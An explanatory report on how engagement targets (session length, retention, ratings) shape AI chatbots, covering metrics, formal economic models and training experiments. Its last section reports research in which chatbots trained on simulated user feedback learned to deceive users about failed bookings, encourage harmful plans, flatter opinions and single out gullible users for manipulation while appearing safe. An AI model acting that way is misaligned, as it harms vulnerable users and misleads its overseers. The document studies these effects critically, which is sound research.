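# How optimisation targets determine whether AI products encourage repeated use

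## Optimisation targets, engagement and user benefit

An optimisation target is the measure that a company trains, tunes or selects an AI system to increase. For a chatbot, it might be the length of a conversation, the share of users who return the next day, the star ratings users give to replies, or the share of tasks the system completes correctly. The benefit to users is usually harder to measure than any of these. People disagreed about how closely such targets match user benefit on video sites and social networks long before they did so about AI assistants and companion chatbots (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or character).

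In a hypothetical example, two companies start from the same base model, a language model with general training but no tuning for a particular product. One company tunes it to complete users' tasks, and the other tunes it to get users to return the next day. A user tells each chatbot that she has a job interview on Thursday and dreads being asked why she left her last job. The chatbot tuned for task completion writes a four-sentence answer she could give and notes which detail to leave out. The chatbot tuned for return opens with sympathy, drafts only the first sentence of an answer, and suggests that they practise a little every evening until Thursday.

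Both replies are polite and accurate. The evening practice might help her more, since several short rehearsals could prepare her more thoroughly than one draft. Or she may have needed only four sentences, not daily practice. Neither the text of the reply nor her return the next day is enough to tell which.

### Where a target enters a product

Engagement means observed use, such as messages sent or days active. The phrase "optimised for engagement" is ambiguous because a product can have an optimisation target in any of five places, and different teams may control those places.

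One optimisation target is the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system grades the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good a response is. What it learns depends on what its training labels counted as good. If paid annotators picked the better of two replies, it learns to predict their preferences. The labels can instead record whether the user sent another message, in which case it learns to predict continued conversation, and training the chatbot on its score favours replies that keep people typing. Companies need a proxy like this because they can't train on engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's character chatbots, explains that there is no way to compute how a small change to the model's weights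 would change people's use of the app.

A company can also apply the target when the chatbot replies, without changing the chatbot's weights. The system drafts several replies, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The companion-chatbot company Chai worked this way, usually with four candidate replies, according to Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. An outsider who inspected only the underlying chatbot's training would miss this target.

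Engineers can also encourage repeated use without retraining a model by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. An engineer might add a line telling the model to end with a question about the user's day, test it on some users, and keep it if more of them return. After enough edits like this, the prompt is tuned to bring users back, even if it never mentions return visits.

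These changes normally have to pass a test before release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. Meta's tests of its character chatbots typically gave each version 10% of traffic and ran for a week. The launch metric is the result that decides whether the new version is released, and it can override every earlier target. Suppose a team trains ten models for accuracy, and the company releases whichever one brings the most people back the next day. The product was trained for accuracy, but the company chose it for return visits. Meta's engineers also chose between two training algorithms based on engagement in A/B tests. Companies also set guardrails, which are limits (on safety violations, for example) that a version must meet whatever its score on the launch metric. Guardrails rule out some candidates but don't change how the rest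 are ranked.

The launch metric is subordinate to the business goal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, though it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. Helping users finish their tasks and increasing weekly use are compatible aims as long as users come back because their tasks get done. Otherwise, the company has to choose which aim to put first.

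Court cases have exposed business goals defined directly as time spent. A 2016 internal email described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, and the Daily Journal reported on internal "milestones" under which daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputed the plaintiff's claims about those benchmarks in court. In August 2026 Meta settled a suit by US states for up to $17 billion while, as Scientific American noted, denying all wrongdoing. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and the option of a feed without personalisation, but they don't prescribe what Meta's ranking systems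 should maximise within that limit.

### What the common measures count

The table shows five common measures for a group of 1,000 new users who join a hypothetical chatbot on a Monday. The definitions of session length, retention and ratings follow Irvine and colleagues.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Average number of user messages in one conversation (some companies use minutes) | 10,000 messages in 1,250 conversations on Monday: 8 |
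| D1 retention | Share of new users active on the day after their first conversation | 400 of 1,000 on Tuesday: 40% |
| D30 retention | Share of new users active on the thirtieth day after it | 90 of 1,000: 9% |
| Daily active users | Everyone who uses the product on a given day | 6,000 on that thirtieth day, of whom 90 joined on the Monday |
| Rating | Share of rated replies that reach a chosen number of stars | 350 of 500 get four stars out of four: 70% |

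Each measure has limitations. D30 retention in this strict form counts only use on day 30, so a person who opens the app on days 29 and 31 counts as lost. Daily active users include both new and returning users, so an advertising campaign can raise the figure while retention falls. Ratings depend on which users choose to respond, and they cluster at the top of the scale. On Chai's platform, 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which makes it hard to tell a very good reply from a fair one.

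Optimising for session length and optimising for return can lead companies to build different products. One user might open a chatbot once a fortnight and send ninety messages in an evening, while another opens it every morning and sends two. A company that optimises session length will favour the first user and might add follow-up questions and longer answers. A company that optimises return will favour the second. It might send her reminders or leave a story unfinished, but it might also just make the answers quick and reliable, since people reopen tools that worked yesterday. In one of Chai's live tests, the reward model that most lengthened conversations did less to improve thirty-day return than one that barely lengthened them. Meta's team also reports the two measures separately, as "breadth" (how many days people are active) and "depth" (how much they use the product, among those who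 use it at all).

Neither is the same as user benefit, which here means what users gain according to their own considered judgement or a validated outcome measure, such as a clinical questionnaire or a test of what they have learned. The ninety messages might have helped the user finish a tax return or kept them up all night. The morning user might be checking her medication or asking for reassurance about a worry that reassurance makes worse. If the woman with the interview gets the job and never needs the chatbot again, she counts as a failure in the retention figures. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for time spent: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked."

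### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that matters but is hard to measure. Chatbot companies tend to use proxies for other proxies. Thirty-day retention takes thirty days to observe, and the same people have to keep the same chatbot for the whole period. So Irvine and colleagues first screened each version by average conversation length, normally over twelve hours, and ran the long test only on versions that beat the previous best. Conversation length was a proxy for retention, and retention was a proxy for whether people found the chatbot engaging. When the system chose a reply, it used a reward model's score as a proxy for all three. Each proxy relies on a correlation that somebody observed or assumed under earlier conditions.

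Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The usual cause is selection. Suppose conversations run longer when the help is good, because people ask for more, and when the chatbot is slow to get to the point. Across versions, these two effects vary independently along bell curves, and helpfulness causes four times as much of the variance in length as slowness does. If the company keeps the version with the longest conversations, on average four fifths of its extra length comes from better help, so length is a decent proxy for helpfulness. But after several rounds the easy gains in helpfulness are gone, and new versions differ mostly in how slowly they get to the point. If the variances are now reversed, only one fifth of the extra length comes from better help. Conversations still get longer,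 although nobody at the company has decided to make the product worse.

A company will notice sooner when its reward model fails to predict engagement than when engagement fails to reflect user benefit. Nie and colleagues describe a version of Meta's chatbot that scored unusually high on a reward model, but a week of live A/B testing showed less use per active user. The same kind of test can miss a gap between engagement and benefit because it measures engagement, so a change that increases use without helping users looks successful. A holdout (a group of users kept on an old version for months) can reveal that an early rise in use later fades, but it also misses harm that doesn't reduce use. Detecting that harm requires data from outside the usage log. OpenAI drew a similar lesson after it withdrew the April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it would work on measuring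 long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

### YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018

Until 2012 YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, including those with misleading thumbnails that people regretted clicking seconds later. In March of that year the company began favouring total viewing time, including time spent on the videos a person watched afterwards. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) records the extension of this change to search in October. YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also mentioned revenue and the several hours a day that households still spent watching television. Views dropped 20% immediately, but the company kept the new target. By 2021 it had qualified its argument, writing in a post that "not all watchtime is equal"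 and describing surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer. This measure is still a proxy, but it is closer to the viewer's own judgement. The same post reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of engagement targets.

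Facebook's change went less well. In January 2018, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between people, especially friends and family. Zuckerberg warned that time on the site would probably fall, and Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut it by roughly 5% by the end of that month. The internal memos behind Hagey and Horwitz (2021), *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, show that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments and other interactions. They also give the formula for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare, with multipliers for how close the people were. In tests that August, time spent was down but the number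 of daily active people was mostly up. In Facebook's surveys that summer, users said their feeds had got worse. People did find posts from close connections more meaningful, but angry posts also drew comments, and publishers and political parties adjusted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but a measure introduced in the name of well-being could now block the fix; according to an internal memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

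### Two questions for the evidence

YouTube in 2012 and OpenAI in 2025 made much the same assumption, that people who watch more or come back must be benefiting. An employee in a Facebook training video expressed the same idea in reverse, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." This assumption is fair for a spreadsheet but less reliable for a product that can influence how much its users want to return. A chatbot has more scope for such influence than a ranked list of other people's videos because it adapts every sentence to the person reading it.

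Researchers need to establish whether the choice of target changes how much people return, and whether people who return more also benefit more. Randomised comparisons between versions tuned for different targets can settle the first question, and companies routinely run such comparisons. The second question needs a measure of benefit that doesn't come from the usage log. It also needs some protection against reverse causation. Lonely people may turn to a companion chatbot more often because they are lonely, and in a simple survey this would look the same as a chatbot making its heavy users lonely.

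## Formal models of when more use means more benefit

Most people have stayed on an app longer than they wanted to. A company that treats use as proof of benefit can't account for this, but several economists and computer scientists have built models that can. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before he notices. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl without knowing whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that somebody will move them out of reach.

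Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model. The company wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour.

### Two selves in one session

A user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive self, who reacts to the item she has just finished, and a reflective self, who thinks ahead. The reflective self's judgement counts as the user's real interest. Four quantities describe the situation:

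- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- **W** is the outside option, the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the span of her interest, the probability after each item that she still has a use for another.
- **p** is "moreishness", the probability that an item sends her straight on to the next one before her reflective self can intervene.

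A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still benefits. She always takes the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). She gains v from each item and gives up W for it, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

The second phase begins when she has had enough. She would now like to leave, but she can do so only when the impulsive self lets go. The chance that it carries her through at least one more item is p, through at least two p², and so on, which makes p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. They bring her nothing and each still costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

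Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. Without moreishness, she consumes five items on average and gains one unit from each. The company can lengthen her sessions by offering content that interests her for longer (raising q) or content that is harder to put down (raising p). The table compares the two.

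| Average session length | Utility if the company raises q and keeps p = 0 | Utility if the company raises p and keeps q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 (p = 0) |
| 6 | 6 | 4 (p = 0.5) |
| 9 | 9 | 1 (p = 0.8) |
| 10 | 10 | 0 (p = 5/6) |

If p rises above 5/6, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a company changes only moreishness, sessions are longest exactly where the user gains nothing. As moreishness rises, the company sees what looks like steady success until the user suddenly quits. The researchers compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

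### Why session length misleads a well-meaning company

If an A/B test finds that sessions average five items in the old version and nine in the new one, the new version may, according to the table, have raised each user's benefit by four units or cut it by four. Testing on more users would give a more precise estimate of the new average but wouldn't show whether benefit rose or fell. Good intentions don't solve the problem either, since the company in the model already has them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plugin that re-ranked a feed for the user's good would face the same problem if it learned only from her behaviour.

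Session length also doesn't depend on v. If the company raises v from 2 to 3, making every item 50% better, the user's benefit doubles from 5 to 10, but her sessions stay the same length. A company that selects for session length would have no reason to keep this improvement.

Sessions can also get longer while benefiting the user less, even without any compulsion. If p stays at zero but the material is stretched so that q rises to 0.9 and the value per item falls to 1.2, sessions last ten items instead of five and the user gains 2 instead of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is not the content that benefits users most, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and less value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A single chatbot reply worth 6 to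 a user who then needs nothing more gives her the same net benefit as the original five-item session. The woman who needed four sentences for her job interview may have been such a user.

Moreishness can also benefit users, because gripping material is often more enjoyable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from five items to six and utility rises from 5 to its maximum of 6. A company that maximises session length will raise p further, to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly fourteen items and utility has fallen to zero. In its early tests, longer sessions would have meant more benefit, which might well persuade the team to keep trusting session length later, when utility is falling.

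Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising session length is safe when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value v is within 0.05 of 2, and sessions with the best content last five items, their bound limits the user's loss to about 0.6 units out of roughly 5. Some products, such as dictionaries, may meet these conditions, but the company can't see p or v.

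Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about their sessions and checking whether longer ones are rated better or worse. If ratings eventually fall as sessions lengthen, p is probably greater than q. Ratings that rise with length are weaker evidence than they seem that longer sessions benefit users. In the example with p = 0.5, twelve-item sessions are worth about 8.8 on average and six-item sessions about 3.4, because the people who stay longest are mostly those who had more use for the content. Yet raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthened sessions and made users worse off. A company's longest sessions can therefore be its most satisfying ones even when lengthening sessions harms users.

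All of this concerns feeds. A chatbot user has to type something before she gets the next reply, which gives the reflective self a chance to step in. An extension of the model covers products in which users choose the next item from several previews. The follow-up questions that some chatbots display under a reply fit this description fairly well. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but each preview can reactivate it. If one preview has a 20% chance of doing so, four together have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of previews that maximised session length was at least as high as the number that was best for the user, although they also constructed a case where it was lower.

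### What return reveals

Return visits look like a better measure than session length because, in this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit. A user who stays away has judged that visiting isn't worth her time, and moreish content within the session can't change that. This is the best theoretical argument for preferring retention, and it supports the view, which OpenAI shares, that people come back to a product because it is useful.

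However, a return shows only that the user expects the visit to be worth more than nothing. The user in the table visits whether her expected benefit is 5, 4 or 1, so her return rate stays the same even after the company has cut her benefit by four fifths.

Whether users return is somewhat more informative in a population, because people's outside options differ. Suppose these options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, with v and q as before. As the company raises p, everybody keeps visiting until p reaches 0.625. At p = 0.8 only 61% still visit, and at p = 0.9 only 21% do. Those who remain have longer sessions, averaging nine and then fourteen items, so the product will look healthy to a company that looks only at active users, even as its audience shrinks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend counting visitors and total use as well as use per visitor.

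In this example, total use peaks at p = 0.625, just before the first users leave. By then, the average benefit has fallen from 5 to 3.3. Requiring the company to keep every user would have ruled out the worst versions, but it would still have allowed the company to reduce the average benefit by a third.

Retention also gives every user the same weight, however much the product benefits them. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives each of 100 users a net benefit of 1. Another version gives 80 of them the same benefit, but gives the other 20, who have some unusual need, a benefit of 10 each. If all 100 users come back in both cases, retention is the same, although the total benefit is 100 for the first version and 280 for the second. If the second version loses even one of the 80, a company that selects for retention will choose the first.

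### Using the timing of return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract more information from return by looking at when it happens. Their idea is that a clickbait article may bring someone back the same evening, while a useful one makes her more likely to return for a long time. They model a user's visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. If s is the time since an earlier visit, the rate at which the user arrives is:

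Baseline rate + the sum over earlier visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here α₁ is the expected number of further visits that a visit triggers through its moreishness, and α₂ is the number it triggers through its usefulness. The β terms set how quickly each influence fades. The central assumption is that the influence of moreishness fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the influence of moreishness has dropped to 2% of its initial strength and that of usefulness to 37%.

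Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a company with enough data can recover the separate influences of moreishness and usefulness from the times of a user's visits and the content she saw. It can then rank content by usefulness alone, which achieved the highest possible utility in their simulations. Ranking by the two influences combined, their model of optimising for engagement, achieved only about half that utility when moreishness and usefulness were even slightly opposed.

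These results come from synthetic data that the researchers generated with the same model, so they show that the method works if people behave as it assumes. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a company could pool the data of similar users. The proof also requires that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. A companion chatbot that remarks on a three-day absence would break this condition.

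A more basic difficulty is that the method separates a fast influence from a slow one, but nothing in the visit data shows that the slow one is usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this. They exclude long-term addiction from the model and warn that a company could increase its daily active users by making sessions so gripping that impulse keeps bringing people back. They still expect their method to point in the right direction on the whole, citing earlier studies that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. That expectation is plausible for a news feed but less safe for any product whose users form lasting habits.

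### Habit, misprediction, reminders and poor alternatives

Social media users do form such habits. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults (summarised in The Hamilton Project, 2026), researchers tested for habit formation and self-control problems across six platforms, counting web browsers as one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report in *Digital Addiction* that when they temporarily paid people to use social media less, use stayed lower after the payments ended. If people had been deciding afresh each day whether a visit was worthwhile, use should have gone straight back up.

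A habit needn't be bad, since people also form habits of exercising or reading. The evidence of a problem comes from another part of the experiment, which let participants limit their own future screen time. Many did, and their use fell substantially. People have little reason to set such limits if they expect to use an app only as much as they want to. Allcott and colleagues estimate with their economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By the same estimate, more than two thirds of use has other causes, which is evidence against the view that all heavy use is compulsive. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it concerns social media in 2020, not chatbots.

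Habit can make a user return to an app more often while her life gets worse. Suppose that an evening with the app is at first worth 1 to her and an evening without it is worth 0. Once she is used to the app, she enjoys it less and feels restless without it, so the two evenings are worth −1 and −3. The gap between them, which is her incentive to open the app, has doubled from 1 to 2, but both options are now worse than either was before.

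The experiment also found that people pay too little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. This matters for the Kleinberg model, where users needn't know p or q but must correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. Suppose the original user, with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. She expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4. Until she learns better, her regular visits result from her mistake and aren't evidence that she benefits.

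Kleinberg and colleagues discuss embedded media, where a person comes across a platform's content somewhere else without seeking it out. They treat this as a visit the reflective self had no chance to refuse. A push notification that opens straight into a conversation works in much the same way. A company that sends more notifications will raise its retention figures but make them weaker evidence that users benefit.

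The user's alternatives also matter. At p = 0.9, a user with an outside option of 1 stays away. A user whose outside option is only 0.5, perhaps because he is housebound or has few friends, gets a value of 3 from the same product and keeps returning for sessions of fourteen items. He may be right to, given his alternatives. But a product can also make the alternatives worse, for example by taking up evenings he used to spend with friends. The model measures utility relative to the outside option, so if W falls from 1 to 0.5 while p is zero, the measured benefit of each visit rises from 5 to 7.5 even though the product has not improved.

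*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models a user whose options each have an enrichment value, which she really wants to maximise, and a temptation value, which affects her choice without doing her any good. She picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two. If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6, a video with enrichment 3 and temptation 6 scores 4.8. A student's alternative is revising (enrichment 8, temptation 1), which scores 3.8. Another person's alternative is scrolling through bad news (enrichment 1, temptation 7), which scores 4.6. Both choose the video. This leaves the student 5 units of enrichment worse off and the other person 2 units better off, but the platform logs the same choice for both.

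Anwar and colleagues conclude that a platform should sometimes try to keep a user and sometimes recommend nothing tempting, or nothing at all. They don't think recommending only worthy material would work. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix by post, returned the disc unwatched after four months, and later watched the film on a fifteen-hour flight. Their method estimates enrichment by combining users' ratings with their choices, assuming that people think more about real value when they rate something than when they choose it. It outperformed simpler recommenders in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, though those ratings don't record what viewers would otherwise have done with their evening.

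Companies may also learn to remove the warning signs that return rates do provide. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports severe addiction patterns in large-scale data from short-video users and presents a simulator meant to help platforms and regulators reduce them. Its discussion adds that the same mechanisms can serve a platform's growth. Similar videos tire people out, so a platform that knows when this happens can vary the content and keep users for longer without "reaching the threshold of burnout". In the Kleinberg model, a company finally learns that it has gone too far when users quit, but a company that schedules content this way might never see that signal.

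### What different revenue models reward

Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out to show that the problem exists without it. In practice, a company's revenue affects which mistakes it has reason to correct. A hypothetical chatbot costs its maker one cent per reply. A light user sends 100 messages a month and a heavy user sends 1,500. The table shows the company's monthly margin on each user, before fixed costs.

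| Source of revenue | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising that earns 1.5 cents per message | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| Flat subscription of $20 | $19 | $5 |
| Usage fee of 2 cents per message | $1 | $15 |
| None yet (investors cover the cost) | −$1 | −$15 |

Advertising revenue rises with use, whether sessions become longer or more frequent. *Attention is all they need* (2024), a paper on the attention economy, connects this business model with the rise of "growth hackers", specialists in attracting and retaining users. Revenue from usage fees also rises with use, but the user sees the bill. In the Kleinberg model, a fee adds to the cost of each item. If it raises that cost from 1 to 1.2, the original user quits once p passes 0.77 instead of 0.83, so the company has slightly less room to make its product compulsive. This protection is weaker when an employer pays the bill.

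Heavy users on a flat subscription bring in less per month than light users, but they can bring in more overall if they stay longer, which the table doesn't show because it covers only one month. Suppose that 80% of light users and 95% of heavy users renew each month. They then stay for five and twenty months on average, and bring in $95 and $100 in total. A customer who sent as few messages as the light user and renewed as reliably as the heavy one would be worth the most, at $380. Subscriptions therefore reward a company much more for bringing users back than for lengthening their conversations. People can renew because the answers are good, but also because they feel attached to a character they greet once a day, or because they forgot to cancel.

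A company funded by investors can lose money on every message and still benefit if user growth raises its valuation. Its incentives then depend on which figures investors look at. OpenAI's missed target of one billion weekly users was a goal of this kind, and it counts anyone who uses the product once a week, however briefly.

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) analyse the difference between advertising and fixed prices more formally. In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but once she has joined, an extra minute on it is worth more to her. She knows this and decides which platforms to join before dividing her time among them. Competing platforms that earn money from attention raise their addictiveness until she is only just willing to join each one. Platforms that charge a fixed price gain nothing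 from additional minutes, so they choose zero addictiveness and charge for the better service.

A better service can leave users worse off once they have paid for it. In one version of Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user who gives *a* units of attention to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets a utility of 1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)). With two platforms and a fixed total of two units of attention, advertising leads each platform to choose a *d* of about 0.51, and the user ends up with a utility of 0.77. Under fixed prices, the two services together are worth 1.26 to her, but she pays 0.80 for them and keeps 0.47. Ichihashi and Kim prove that with at least two platforms and a fixed supply of attention, users always do better under advertising in this model. This is because addictive services compete more strongly for the user's time, so each has to offer her a better deal to get her to join.

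This result gives reason to doubt that charging users solves the problem, but it assumes that users foresee how a service will affect them before they sign up. The findings on social media habits make this assumption questionable. The price in the model is also a single payment on joining. A monthly subscription has to be renewed, which gives the company an interest in the user's habits that the model leaves out.

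Ichihashi and Kim also find that competition can make platforms more addictive. If people already spend all their available time on a single platform, it gains nothing by becoming more addictive. If they split that time between two platforms, each would become more addictive to take time from the other. A legal cap on total screen time doesn't remove this motive. A separate cap on each platform could remove it, provided the regulator set the cap at the time people would spend there if none of the services were addictive. The two-hour default for under-18s in Meta's 2026 settlement is closer to a per-platform cap, although nothing in the model suggests that two hours is the right level.

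In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It said that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. In February Anthropic announced that its chatbot Claude would stay free of ads, and argued that ads would give it a reason to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they come back. OpenAI's commitment on time spent doesn't cover how often people return, which also increases the number of ads they see. Anthropic has given up one source of revenue that rewards frequent use, but it still sells subscriptions, which depend on people renewing.

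## Training experiments with simulated users

In the Kleinberg model, harmful content already exists and the company only has to select it, whereas a chatbot would have to learn to produce harmful replies during training. Researchers can check whether this happens by training the same chatbot on different targets and comparing the results. Using real people would expose some of them to whatever the chatbot learned, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. The second model gets a description of a person, reads each reply, and then rates it or writes the next message. Researchers can change the target, or the share of simulated users who reward flattery, while keeping everything else the same.

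### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues established the basic design for these experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned |
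|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
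| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's own opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and started from about 128,000 different openings. In three of the settings, another copy of Llama supplied the ratings. For action advice, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough.

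The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from separate examples of good and bad replies. Other common methods need two replies to the same message, which a company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually doesn't have. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers picked out the conversations with especially high or low ratings. KTO then made replies like those in the high-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the low-rated ones less likely. The chatbot first produced harmful replies through ordinary random variation, without being told to manipulate anyone, and within a few rounds they had become common in all four settings. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

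Some of these results follow directly from the design. Every user in the first version of therapy-talk rewarded encouragement. In action advice, users who took the harmful option enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A chatbot trained on ratings that favour harmful replies will presumably learn to give them eventually, but here this overcame the safety training surprisingly quickly.

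A second version of therapy-talk is more informative because most of its users rewarded good advice. The researchers called the rest "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and described them in the background text as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. It did so even when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible in the text.

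A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot gets 980 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice and 20 if it encourages everyone, but it gets all 1,000 if it can tell the two groups apart and respond accordingly. Once it satisfies the majority, it can only score higher by exploiting the minority. The company would see its approval rate rise from 98% to 100%. If it read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none involved any of the 20 users.

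The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried helped in some settings and backfired in others. Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). A harmful model could therefore look safer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to spot. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a follow-up, returns to the action-advice and political settings, with some users who want validation for drinking and others who are open to being dissuaded. Its main result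 is that safety training can reduce or worsen the learned harm, depending on how the researchers design the setting.

Having the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues found that it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a company that relied on these explanations would wrongly conclude that its product served users' interests.

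### Rewarding engagement directly

A thumbs-up is a rating, and people can rate a chatbot highly without using it much. Years before ChatGPT, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, compared several signs of engagement as rewards. Their data came from real people, who had chatted online with more than 40 different models and left about 45,000 usable pairs of messages and replies. The researchers trained new chatbots on this fixed record ("offline") so that nobody had to talk to a half-trained one. They also penalised the chatbots for drifting away from ordinary language, in effect maximising:

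Reward ÷ *c* − divergence from the original language model

The constant *c* sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Without the penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions asked only questions, made them as long as possible, and produced lines such as "where did you say to me?"

To reward conversation length, the researchers gave each reply credit for the total number of turns, with the most credit going to the last replies. To reward laughter, they counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's messages. The table shows how new human testers rated chatbots that were each trained on a single reward. Each total is the sum of five seven-point scales, including quality and empathy, so the maximum is 35.

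| Training reward | Average total rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.6 |
| Positive sentiment in the user's messages | 15.4 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 14.7 |
| Conversation length | 13.6 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 |
| Laughter | 13.0 |

This is only weak evidence against rewarding conversation length in particular. The margins of error are 1.4 to 1.9 points, and every reward made the chatbot worse, probably because the small dataset made it repetitive. The original chats give a better reason to doubt length as a reward, because the replies that users upvoted did not come from longer conversations than the rest. Jaques and colleagues therefore left length out of their combined reward. The choice of reward did affect the chatbots' manner. Those rewarded only for laughter also became extremely supportive and cheerful.

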